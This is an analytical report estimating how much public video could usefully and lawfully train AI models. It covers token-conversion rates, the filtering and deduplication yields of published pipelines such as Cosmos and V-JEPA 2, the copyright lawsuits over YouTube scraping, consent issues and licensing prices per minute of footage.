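The supply of video can look negligible or enormous, depending on the rate used. Three tokens a second is the most defensible rate for a model that needs language, and 22 is a reasonable guess if the model also learns from the pictures. At 290, a model would have to learn as much from one small still as from about 230 words of prose, which seems optimistic for ordinary footage. The rate of 1,024 is the number of tokens Chameleon processes, and is better treated as a measure of the processing required than of the video's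 worth in text tokens. All of the totals below include near-identical clips, and they triple if there are 30 trillion seconds of public video.

| Text tokens per second | Total for 10 trillion seconds | Multiple of the raw text on the indexed web (510T) | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30T | 0.06 | A transcript, if someone speaks all the time |
| 22 | 220T | 0.4 | One still per second, as a rough likeness |
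| 290 | 2,900T | 5.7 | One still per second, in more detail |
| 1,024 | 10,240T | 20 | One still per second, as Chameleon processes it |

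## How much survives deduplication and quality filtering

Developers discard much of the video they collect before training on it. Published pipelines keep about 3% to 49% of clips, so the choice of pipeline alone can change an estimate of usable video more than tenfold. Published retention rates also use different units (hours of footage, clips, or whole files), and a rate for one unit can't be applied to another.

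### Cutting, filtering and balancing

To prepare video for training, developers first cut it at scene changes so that each clip shows one continuous shot. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) is NVIDIA's report on its first Cosmos models, which generate video for developing robots and self-driving cars. It compares several programs for finding the cuts between shots. On a test set called ClipShots, a simple program that looks for sudden colour changes found 60% of the cuts, and about 60% of the cuts it reported were false. The neural network that NVIDIA chose found 77%, and 31% of the cuts it reported were false. Some clips still contain a cut after this step.

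Cutting videos into shots also loses footage, because developers discard very short shots. The minimum length was two seconds for NVIDIA's first Cosmos models, four for the YouTube footage in Meta's V-JEPA 2, and five for the later Cosmos-Predict2.5. A fast-edited TikTok clip could have no shots long enough to keep.

The first Cosmos pipeline then applied several filters:

- A motion classifier removed clips that were static or shook abruptly.
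- A quality model, trained on human ratings, removed the 15% of clips with the most blur, noise and similar faults. A second model scored appearance, but NVIDIA set a lenient threshold because a robot has little use for beautiful footage.
- A text classifier removed clips with a lot of writing added in editing. It ignored writing in the scene itself, such as street names.
- A content classifier removed video games, animation and abstract patterns, which could teach a model unrealistic motion.

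A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, then used eight frames from each surviving clip to write a description averaging 97 words. Captioning removes no clips, but it is slow. One NVIDIA H100 chip captioned just under two clips a second. At that speed, captioning the 6 billion clips that Cosmos-Predict2.5 started with would take about 850,000 chip-hours, compared with 28,000 for the 200 million it kept. It therefore makes sense to run the filters that need little compute before captioning.

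Clips usually have to pass every filter, so the losses compound. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a report on an interactive video model, describes six classes of filter, all of which a clip must pass. If six independent filters each passed 80% of clips, 26% would survive, and if each passed 60%, fewer than 5% would.

Finally, developers adjust the mix of training data, so a video that passes every filter can still contribute very little. NVIDIA used more clips of people handling objects and fewer of landscapes. For V-JEPA 2, Meta set each source's share of the training. General YouTube videos made up 19 million of the 22 million samples but received 19% of the training, while 1 million still images from ImageNet received 25%, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

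### Finding near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find, but the same clip may also exist with a new caption, a different crop or a lower resolution. Semantic deduplication compares content instead of files. A neural network turns each image or clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what it shows, and the pipeline measures how closely two embeddings u and v point in the same direction:

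$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the similarity between two clips' embeddings exceeds a threshold, often 0.95, the pipeline keeps only one of the clips. Comparing every pair among 100 million clips would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. SemDeDup, a method published in 2023, sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar content and compares only within each cluster. Using 10,000 clusters of equal size cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. SemDeDup removed half of the images in a subset of LAION with minimal loss of performance.

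NVIDIA used the same approach for its first Cosmos models. It kept the highest-resolution version of each match and removed about 30% of the training data. The share removed depends heavily on earlier curation. Most of the annotated images and videos that teach Cosmos 3 to answer questions came from an existing curated collection, and deduplication removed only 4.23% of the full set (*Cosmos 3* (2026)). It also compared the questions and answers, so the same picture with a different question didn't count as a copy.

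As developers collect more of the world's video, a larger share of what they collect will probably be duplicates. Suppose every clip exists in two places and a developer collects a random share p of all uploads. The other copy of any collected clip is also in the collection with probability p, so deduplication removes a fraction p/2 of the collection. Cosmos-Predict2.5 started from 35 million hours of video, about 1.3% of a total stock of 10 trillion seconds. Under these assumptions, a collection of that size would lose only 0.6% of its clips, while a collection of the whole stock would lose half. Real collections aren't random, but the survival rates measured on today's datasets are probably higher than the rate for the whole stock would be.

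### Matching images with their descriptions

Quality filtering of image datasets for vision-language models also tests whether the text describes the picture. CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, produces an embedding of the image and another of the text, and high similarity between them suggests a good match. A photograph of a heron would score well with the label "grey heron on a riverbank" but poorly with "IMG_2041".

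In DataComp, Gadre and colleagues started with the 12.8 billion image-text pairs in CommonPool. They kept the 30% whose text best matched the image and, from those, only the pairs with images similar to ones in ImageNet. This left 1.4 billion pairs, or 11%. A CLIP model trained on them identified 79.2% of ImageNet images correctly without specific training for the task, 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's model of the same size with the same training compute. Some of that gain may come from choosing training images that resemble the test images.

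The images for Cosmos 3's video and image generator had almost the same yield. NVIDIA started with 7.8 billion raw images and used 767 million, or 10%. It discarded collages, watermarked pictures, explicit material, pictures on a white background (which would include many product photos) and pictures that scored too low for appearance. The two yields are probably similar by coincidence, since the filters have little in common. But if 10% is typical, about 10 billion of the roughly 100 billion images that crawlers can reach would remain.

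### The published yields for video

Few developers publish enough detail to calculate what share of their data survives deduplication and filtering. *VidaForge* (2026), which introduces an open pipeline for studying video data, found that the technical reports for many leading video models give few or no details about how their developers processed the training data.

| Dataset | Before | After | Yield | Unit |
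|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion (2023) | 577 million | 152 million | 26% | Clips |
| Stable Video Diffusion (2023) | 212 years | 51 years | 24% | Running time |
| First Cosmos models (January 2025) | Not stated | About 100 million | 30% | Clips |
| V-JEPA 2, YouTube part (June 2025) | 316 million | 115 million | 36% | Scenes |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (November 2025) | Over 6 billion | About 200 million | 3% to 4% | Clips |
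| Cosmos 3 (June 2026) | 3 billion videos | 348 million clips | None | Files before, clips after |
| VidaForge experiment (September 2026) | 716,000 | 352,000 | 49% | Clips |

*Stable Video Diffusion* (Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2023) gives the oldest and clearest figures, covering both the number of clips and their total running time. Its filters removed clips with little motion, a lot of text, low aesthetic scores or captions that matched poorly. They kept 26% of the clips but only 24% of the running time, because the surviving clips were slightly shorter on average (10.5 seconds compared with 11.6).

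The Cosmos-Predict2.5 pipeline kept a far smaller share. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that 200 million of 6 billion clips survived, which is 3.3%, though it gives the yield as about 4%. It doesn't give the surviving clips' total running time. The original clips came from 35 million hours of raw video, so they averaged at most 21 seconds. If the surviving clips average 10 to 20 seconds, they total 0.6 to 1.1 million hours, or about 1.6% to 3.2% of the raw footage.

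The 30% for the first Cosmos models is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's other numbers. If 100 million clips were 30% of the total, there would have been about 330 million before filtering. Even if every clip lasted the maximum of 60 seconds, they would total only 5.6 million of the 20 million hours NVIDIA collected. Shots under two seconds can't plausibly account for the rest. Perhaps "about 100 million" is a very rough figure, or the 30% leaves out some earlier losses. By running time, the 100 million clips are at most 8% of the raw footage.

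V-JEPA 2's 36% reflects selection by content rather than visual quality. Meta grouped the YouTube scenes into 1.5 million clusters and kept the 210,000 that contained at least one match for a video in four smaller datasets, which mostly show people performing actions. Even a sharp, well-lit scene would be discarded if its cluster had no match. VidaForge's 49% is high partly because its videos came from an existing research dataset and had already been selected once.

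For Cosmos 3, the ratio of 348 million to 3 billion (12%) doesn't measure the share of footage that survived, because one source video can produce dozens of clips or none.

### When strict filtering stops paying

Most evidence favours filtering when a developer has more video than it can train on. Blattmann and colleagues trained one model on 9.8 million unfiltered clips and another on the 2.3 million that passed their filters, and human raters preferred the second model's output. Filtered clips also gave better results when they compared 50 million of each, and the advantage persisted after further training on high-quality video. Quantity mattered too, since 50 million filtered clips gave better results than 2.3 million for the same amount of training.

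*VidaForge* tested what happens when strict selection forces a developer to repeat clips. The researchers trained a video generator and a version of V-JEPA 2 from scratch, processing about 580,000 clips in each run. One training set contained all the clips, each used once. The others contained half as many, each used twice, drawn from the selected clips, the rejected clips, or a random mixture.

| Training set | Different clips | Passes | Video generation score | Action recognition accuracy |
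|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 580,000 | 1 | 60.6 | 16.3% |
| Selected | 290,000 | 2 | 59.7 | 15.7% |
| Random | 290,000 | 2 | 59.5 | 15.3% |
| Rejected | 290,000 | 2 | 59.4 | 15.1% |

Training on all the clips gave the best results on both tests, beating the selected clips in all three runs of each model. Selection helped a little at equal size, but halving the number of different clips hurt more than selection helped. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gaps, because the video generator couldn't yet produce coherent video consistently and the fully trained V-JEPA 2 scores 77.3% on the same action test. The rejected clips were only slightly worse than the selected ones, which suggests that rejected clips are often still useful.

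Meta's results are mixed. Training on the curated YouTube footage alone improved average accuracy by 1.4 points over the uncurated version. When Meta combined the footage with its other sources, the curated mix scored slightly lower than the uncurated one on one motion test (72.8% versus 73.3%). In long training runs, however, the uncurated mix stopped improving.

More data is valuable partly because it covers more situations. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared V-JEPA 2 with its predecessor, which had one-eleventh as many clips and less training. V-JEPA 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate on a test of simple hand movements but 9 points more accurate on a test using kitchen footage. A filter that selects for a narrow target may improve results there and hurt them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues, who worked with 100 billion images, similarly warned that CLIP-based quality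 filters can reduce the diversity of a dataset's images.

The effect of scarcity can be estimated with a simple inequality. Suppose a developer has enough compute to train once on all its video, or many times on the filtered part. Filtering is the better choice if

$$q > \frac{1}{y\,m}$$

where q is the value of a filtered second relative to an average unfiltered one, y is the yield, and m is the multiplier for repetition. With a yield of 24%, the developer would repeat the filtered video about four times, for a multiplier of about 3.9 under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Filtered video then has to be only 8% better than average. With a yield of 4%, it would take 25 passes, and the same formula gives a multiplier of 13, so filtered video has to be about twice as good. Under the more cautious limit of five that Villalobos and colleagues used for text, it has to be five times as good.

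Strict filtering makes sense while video is abundant, but developers would probably relax it if they ran short, so a 4% yield partly reflects how much video a developer decides it needs. Developers already vary filtering by training stage. For Cosmos 3 pretraining, NVIDIA rejects clips with split screens or no motion but keeps those with text overlays, motion blur or compression noise. Later stages use stricter thresholds. For its question-answering data, NVIDIA had a model grade each example from 1 to 5 on several criteria. For pretraining, it kept the 78% that scored at least 2 on every criterion, and for fine-tuning, only the 46% with perfect scores.

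### What the filters would do to ordinary uploads

None of these datasets is a random sample of public video. NVIDIA started with footage of driving, object handling and other subjects it wanted, in 720p or better for the first Cosmos models. By contrast, researchers at the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure watched and classified part of their random sample of YouTube videos, and nearly 30% were about video games. The rest included homework assignments, class lectures, recorded Zoom meetings, slideshows of still photos and three-second clips of ceremonies with no context.

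The Cosmos filters would remove most of the game footage and slideshows. They might also remove a lecture, since it has little motion and a lot of added text, even though its soundtrack could be more useful for training a language model than drone footage of a beach. The share of video that survives a pipeline built for video generators therefore doesn't apply to a developer who wants speech.

The 10% to 40% yield that Villalobos and colleagues used for text doesn't transfer to video either. It applies to text that has already been deduplicated, whereas most of the video yields include the removal of near-copies. Text filters are also designed to improve language models, while most of these video filters select for realistic motion and a clean picture. The text yield is a better guide for transcripts. Applied to the 10T to 25T tokens of speech estimated for 10 trillion seconds of video, it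 would leave 1T to 10T tokens, before removing duplicates such as repeated songs and reposted clips.

View counts are easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to which videos are worth keeping. Filtering by popularity could remove most videos, since only 13% of the YouTube sample had more than 1,000 views and about 5% had none. The top 16 videos accounted for more than half of all views, but a model needs to train on a video only once or a few times, however popular it is. A plumber's unedited recording of a repair may have 40 views and show something that few other videos do, while a hit song with a billion views and thousands of reposts may add almost nothing for a model that has already processed similar music videos.

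Some unpopular videos, such as the barely audible ceremony clips, are probably of little use for training. A filter based on views would remove them along with the lectures and repairs. The published yields don't show how much of that 87% is worth keeping, but a developer could find out by comparing models of the same size trained on equal amounts of popular and unpopular video.

The largest group of videos in Steel and colleagues' TikTok sample showed a person talking to the camera, which is useful for speech but adds little visual variety. A developer who excluded videos featuring children for safety or privacy reasons would lose about 18% of the sample before applying any quality filter.

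### Videos made by AI

AI-generated clips can contaminate a dataset, because a model trained on them may learn the generator's mistakes, such as objects that vanish or hands that merge. At least 0.5% of TikTok posts were AI-generated in data from April 2024, before OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public. The share among new uploads is almost certainly higher now, but I know of no random sample that measures it.

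Most of YouTube's footage was uploaded before AI-generated video became a problem. The library grew from about 8.0 trillion seconds in mid-2024 to between 8.8 and 10 trillion at the end of 2025. If AI had made a quarter of the added footage, it would account for 2% to 5% of the total. A developer who excluded everything uploaded after mid-2024 would still have 80% to 91% of the footage, but that cutoff would exclude a larger share each year as the library grows.

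Quality filters may make the contamination worse. They favour sharp, well-lit clips with smooth motion and no added text, which is what video generators are built to produce. Suppose 2% of the raw clips are AI-generated, and the filters pass 40% of those but only 4% of the rest. AI-generated clips would then make up about 17% of the training set. These pass rates are invented, but they illustrate how a small share of raw uploads could become a large share of the filtered data.

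Synthetic material isn't always harmful. NVIDIA carefully selected synthetic images to cover rare objects and combinations when training Cosmos 3, and they made up 36% of the image mixture in the middle stage of training. Unlabelled synthetic uploads are harder to handle because the developer doesn't know which generator made them or which mistakes to look for.

### From 10 trillion seconds to a training set

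Applying the yields by running time to the low estimate of public video gives a rough range for how much would survive. The low case uses 2%, which is within the range estimated for Cosmos-Predict2.5, and the high case uses Stable Video Diffusion's 24%.

| | Low yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|
| Raw public video | 10 trillion seconds | 10 trillion seconds |
| Share of running time kept | 2% | 24% |
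| Usable video | 0.2 trillion seconds | 2.4 trillion seconds |
| If half of that is reposts | 0.1 trillion seconds | 1.2 trillion seconds |

With 30 trillion raw seconds, all the results would triple. The high case is generous, because the 24% applies to clips that Blattmann and colleagues had already collected and cut. The share that survives could also be below 2%. If Cosmos 3's 3 billion source videos were as long as the average YouTube video in Omdia's estimate (305 seconds), they would total 0.9 trillion seconds. At 10 to 20 seconds each, the clips NVIDIA kept would then be only 0.4% to 0.8% of the footage. NVIDIA's report doesn't give the length of the source videos, which may have been much shorter.

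Even the low case is large compared with the video developers say they have trained on. The conversions below assume 10 to 20 seconds per clip for the two Cosmos datasets.

| Training set | Published size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 152 million clips | 1.6 billion seconds |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | About 200 million clips | 2 to 4 billion seconds |
| V-JEPA 2 | 22 million samples, about 1.7 million hours | At most 6.2 billion seconds |
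| Cosmos 3 | 348 million clips | 3.5 to 7 billion seconds |

The low case of 0.2 trillion seconds is about 30 times the upper estimate for Cosmos 3, and the high case is over 300 times as much. The disclosed datasets have also grown slowly. Cosmos 3 has 2.3 times as many clips as Stable Video Diffusion had two and a half years earlier, while text datasets have historically grown about that much every year. In Meta's line of models, the number of videos has barely changed since V-JEPA 2, and most of the growth is in images. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) reports training on 145 million images and 24 million video samples, and says this matches the overall size of the dataset for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2.

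Companies with large video platforms may have trained on far more video than anyone has reported. For developers who disclose their data, collecting video, processing it and getting permission to use it are currently tighter limits than the amount that could survive filtering.

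## How much may lawfully be used, and at what price

How much public video a developer may train on depends first on whether the developer is Google. Google owns YouTube, which holds 8.8 to 10 trillion of the 10 to 30 trillion seconds of public video, and uploaders cannot opt out of Google training on their videos. Every other company needs the uploaders' permission, which they withhold by default.

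Four barriers can stop a developer from using a video that anyone can watch. Someone owns the copyright, possibly a record label or studio rather than the uploader. The platform's terms may forbid downloading, and its software may be designed to prevent it. The people in the video may never have agreed to become training data. The platform's owner may want to keep the files for its own models. A licence from the uploader removes the copyright barrier only if the uploader owns everything in the video, including the music, and it leaves the other three in place.

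### Google's position and everyone else's

YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting that lets uploaders allow outside AI companies to train on their videos. The setting is off by default, and uploaders who turn it on can choose particular companies or all of them. YouTube may share a video with a company only if every other rights holder has also agreed. YouTube doesn't arrange payment, and its terms prohibit unauthorized downloading and scraping.

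YouTube's opt-in setting for third-party AI training doesn't apply to Google. When YouTube introduced it in December 2024, uploaders still couldn't opt out of Google training on their videos (Peters, 2024, *YouTube is letting creators opt in to allowing third-party AI training*). Google faces other legal risks, because a song or film clip in a video may belong to someone who never dealt with YouTube. Copyright owners are already suing Google over its generative models, and Cleary Gottlieb (2026) expected motions during 2026 that could decide the case.

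YouTube's initial list had 18 outside companies, according to BOOM's *YouTube Gives Creators Control Over Third-Party AI Training on Their Content*. A listed company still needs each uploader's permission to use their videos. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* names most of the companies, including Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Runway. YouTube creators have since sued all seven for allegedly taking videos without permission.

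Researchers could estimate how many YouTube videos outside companies may use by checking a random sample like the one McGrady and colleagues drew. YouTube makes each video's permission status available through its public data service. If 1% of videos were open to all companies and were of average length, they would total about 90 to 100 billion seconds, more than ten times the footage in the largest disclosed training sets.

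TikTok's terms also forbid automated collection. Steel and colleagues acknowledged breaking those terms to gather their sample, and argued that the public benefit of understanding the platform justified it. A company collecting videos for a commercial model would have a harder time making that argument.

### The lawsuits over YouTube downloads

Developers have used YouTube's videos without permission. In April 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had built its speech-recognition model Whisper to turn video soundtracks into training text and had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube. AITnews (2024) repeated this report in its coverage of a lawsuit that the creator David Millette filed against OpenAI that August, seeking more than $5 million for himself and other creators. It also noted accusations that Anthropic, Apple, Salesforce and Nvidia had used datasets containing YouTube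 subtitles. A million hours is about 0.04% of YouTube's present library, and at three tokens a second, the transcripts would come to 11 billion tokens. We can therefore infer little from this best-known case about how much a developer could take.

More recent lawsuits target the downloading itself. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channels, and the owners of two golf channels have sued Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Snap. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Nvidia, dated 26 November, alleges that the company got round YouTube's technical protections to take millions of videos. The plaintiffs rely on section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

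By early November 2026, judges had refused to dismiss at least four cases of this kind. One judge let the Snap case proceed in August. Another let the ByteDance case proceed on 2 October, finding it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of the protections, as Atkins (2026) reported in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Judge Richard Seeborg did the same in the Apple case later that month. TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead* lists the cases against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon as still pending. In New York, a judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, which makes video generators, as Lidgett (2026) reported in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

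At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so none of these rulings means that a company did what the creators allege.

The main dispute is whether YouTube controls access to its videos or only tries to prevent copying. Section 1201 bans circumventing access controls but not copy controls. Apple argues that there is no access control to break because anyone can watch the videos. HotHardware's *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case* quotes its filing: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." In a brief against OpenAI, Ted Entertainment (2026) replies that permission to stream a video isn't permission to obtain the underlying file.

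YouTube protects its videos mainly with a rolling cipher, which scrambles part of each video's streaming address and keeps changing it. A browser works out the correct address by running YouTube's code, and a downloading tool has to do the same without YouTube's authority. Seeborg accepted that such measures restrict access to YouTube's streaming technology, and that reaching the videos another way can circumvent them.

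By contrast, in December 2025 a New York court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt file, which lists the pages a website asks crawlers to leave alone. Sookman (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that a crawler only has to disregard such a file to get past it. Under these rulings, section 1201 protects text on an open website less than it protects a video on YouTube, even if both owners object equally to training.

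Record labels have made the same argument about audio. They allege that the music generator Udio copied their songs from YouTube with a tool that saves streams as files (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Judge Alvin Hellerstein let that claim proceed on 15 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). On 18 August, a federal judge in Massachusetts let labels add a similar claim to their case against Suno, another music generator (Saylor, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026).

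Some lawyers think these courts are stretching the law. In *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, McCarthy (2026) criticises an earlier California ruling, Cordova v. Huneault, about people who reposted someone's YouTube videos. He points out that scrambled addresses, expiring links and limits on request rates are standard on the web, so treating them as access controls could make a lot of ordinary data collection illegal. He also notes that appeal courts disagree about whether section 1201 applies when the copying wouldn't infringe copyright. Under the broader reading, a developer could be liable for how it got the videos even if a court found the training lawful.

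Adult-film producers have sued over downloading too, but under ordinary copyright law. Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media allege that computers on Meta's network used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download nearly 2,400 of their films. They want $359 million, or about $150,000 per film, the most US law allows for wilful infringement of a single work. Meta argued that the pattern looked more like private use by individuals. Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk* (2026) describes how Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the case on 11 June 2026. She didn't need to know which model had used the films, because the producers' claim was about the downloads.

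### Whether training is fair use

A developer that obtains a video lawfully still copies it during training, so it needs either a licence or an exception to copyright. In the United States, the exception is fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The most important questions for AI are whether training gives the work a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, and whether it damages the owner's market.

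ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 113 copyright suits against AI companies on 23 May 2026. The main fair-use rulings so far all concern text:

| Case | Court and date | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Northern District of California, 23 June 2025 | Training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a general library wasn't | Whether a company may download pirated copies only for training |
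| Kadrey v. Meta | Northern District of California, 25 June 2025 | Meta won because 13 authors hadn't shown harm to their market | Whether better evidence of harm would defeat fair use |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries wasn't fair use | Whether training generative AI is fair use |

Anthropic settled the claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over its conduct up to August 2025 and doesn't cover its models' outputs. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Judge William Alsup didn't decide in the Bartz ruling whether a company could download pirated books solely for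 training, because Anthropic had also kept the books for other uses. A video developer therefore can't assume that a good legal argument for training on data will also excuse how it collected that data.

The Third Circuit's ruling is the first from a federal appeals court, but the case is unusual. ROSS used 2,243 summaries to build a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters's research service, and its tool returned existing passages instead of writing new ones. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) adds that ROSS didn't need the summaries, since it could have trained on the judicial opinions for free. A company training a general video model on cooking clips and holiday footage would have a stronger argument that its use serves a new purpose.

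The part of the ruling most relevant to video is that the Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for training data, even though Thomson Reuters hadn't licensed its summaries to anyone else. Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected this reasoning as circular in the Meta case, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that lost fee always counted as harm, this factor would always favour the owner. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the two views may be compatible if courts consider licensing only when the use isn't transformative. Companies already pay for training video, so creators would have contracts to show a court that followed the Third Circuit.

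No comparable US ruling covers images, video or recorded sound. Artists' claims against the image-generator company Stability AI were undecided in January 2026, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected key motions later that year. In August, film studios were still arguing with the image company Midjourney over the scope of their case (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September to rule that its training is fair use, but that case also concerns text. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some isn't, which leaves the matter to the courts.

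### Text and data mining in Europe

European copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Its Article 4 gives everyone else, including companies, a similar right unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved that right, for example in a form that a crawler can read. UK law allows such copying only for non-commercial research.

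EU rules leave unclear whether permission to watch a YouTube stream counts as lawful access to the file, and whether a ban on scraping in YouTube's terms can reserve the rights of millions of uploaders who own their videos. If permission to watch is enough and the ban does not reserve uploaders' rights, a company might have a better case for mining YouTube in the EU than in the United States.

The European ruling most directly about dataset building concerns LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B. Photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while assembling its dataset. In December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court held that the text-and-data-mining exception covered LAION's work (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). The court ruled on the creation of a dataset, so a company that trains a commercial model on the listed images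 can't rely on the decision alone.

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v. Stability AI that the trained image model wasn't an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the model was trained in the UK, so the court didn't decide whether training there would be lawful. But the same month, a Munich court found that OpenAI's language models contained song lyrics in a form that users could reproduce. The cases involved different models and different laws, and neither was about video.

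Even where owners can refuse access unless they are paid, the money may not reach the people who made the work. In video, a studio or label that owns the rights could collect the fee while the director or musician gets nothing. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a legal analysis of this problem that considers levies on AI companies as an alternative.

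### The people in the videos

A copyright licence comes from the owner of a recording, who often isn't the person in it. Someone who films a street market can license the footage without asking any of the shoppers. Privacy law may still protect the shoppers, and a developer would find it nearly impossible to contact them.

Children are a difficult case because they appear in so many videos. Steel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect children, and it flagged 18% of TikTok videos. On labelled test videos, 88% of those it flagged contained a child, and it caught 81% of the videos with children. If it is equally accurate across the platform, the true share of videos with children is nearly 20%. A developer who removed every flagged video would still have children in about one in 22 of the rest, or around 1.6 billion videos a year at TikTok's rate of 42 billion lasting posts a year.

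Consent can also change after someone posts a video. A company that copies TikTok videos as soon as they appear will collect many that users later delete or make private. Deleting them from the dataset doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by paying people to film themselves. In Connecticut Public's *He filmed himself doing household tasks* (2026), the journalist Reece Rogers describes strapping a camera to his head and recording chores for companies that supply robot developers. The person filming knows what the video is for, and the camera mostly records their hands. Their consent is much clearer than consent buried in a platform's terms, but this approach works only for new footage.

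### What developers pay for video

In January 2025, AI companies were paying $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage, and most of it sold for $1 to $2. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, in a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2025). Hundreds of creators were selling footage to buyers including OpenAI, Google and the video company Moonvalley. Drone footage, 4K footage and 3D animation sold for more.

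Italy Meets Hollywood's *How Creators Are Licensing Their Content to Train AI* (2025) gives a top price of $6 a minute and reports that buyers want large collections, such as 1,000 hours or more. At $1 to $2 a minute, 1,000 hours would bring in $60,000 to $120,000. Bloomberg described deals worth thousands of dollars, so some buyers evidently accept much less footage. Buyers of general training data are also less interested in videos of people talking to the camera, the most common kind in the TikTok sample.

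According to The Decoder, contracts for footage bar AI companies from making digital copies of the creators, reproducing exact scenes or using the material in ways that damage a creator's reputation. A developer might pay less if the contract left out these limits, but it would probably find fewer willing sellers.

Prices outside this range are harder to interpret. Sinima, a new hosting platform, values footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, or $67 to $125 a minute, and promises creators 85% of any sale. No Film School's *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* takes these figures from Sinima's rate card, which lists asking prices rather than completed sales. At the other extreme, Rogers suggested that a company might pay $20 an hour for first-person chore videos, or 33 cents a minute. He also said that a one-minute clip might earn a dollar or two, which doesn't match that rate. Both figures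 are what the person filming receives. The data company then processes the clips and resells them at a price he didn't give.

Professional archives offer larger quantities. The streaming company CuriosityStream has over 2.5 million hours of video and audio to license, according to a press release by its partner Versos AI (2026). Versos AI also works with studios and other owners that have more than a million hours between them. Together these collections hold at most 12.6 billion seconds, or about 0.1% of the low estimate for public video.

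CuriosityStream's accounts suggest that buyers take only part of such a library or pay a lower rate for bulk. The company had total revenue of $18.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 and worked with nine licensing partners, according to the *Earnings call transcript* (2025). At $1 a minute, a single licence for all 2.5 million hours would cost $150 million, about eight times that quarter's revenue.

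### The cost of the whole stock

The price of a minute of video converts into a price for text-equivalent tokens as

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{10^6 \times p}{60 \times r}$$

where p is the price per minute in dollars and r is the number of text tokens that a second of video is worth. The table uses 22 tokens a second and prices from the cheapest commissioned footage to Sinima's lowest asking price.

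| Price per minute | One million hours | 10 trillion seconds | Per million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | $20 million | $56 billion | $250 | Possible pay for filming chores |
| $1 | $60 million | $167 billion | $760 | Low end of reported deals |
| $2 | $120 million | $333 billion | $1,500 | Top of the usual range |
| $4 | $240 million | $667 billion | $3,000 | High end of reported deals |
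| $67 | $4 billion | $11 trillion | $51,000 | Sinima's lowest asking price |

The number of tokens counted per second of video affects the price per token more than the range of reported deals does. At $1 a minute, a million tokens cost $5,600 if a second of video counts as only its three tokens of speech, but $57 if it counts as 290. A developer buying video for its language data would therefore pay a high price per token and use only a small part of what it bought.

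No developer would buy all 10 trillion seconds, because filtering would remove most of them. Buying only the 2% to 24% that passes the filters would cost $3.3 billion to $40 billion at $1 a minute, and four times that at $4. This estimate is optimistic, since someone has to process the rejected footage too, and the best clips may cost more than average.

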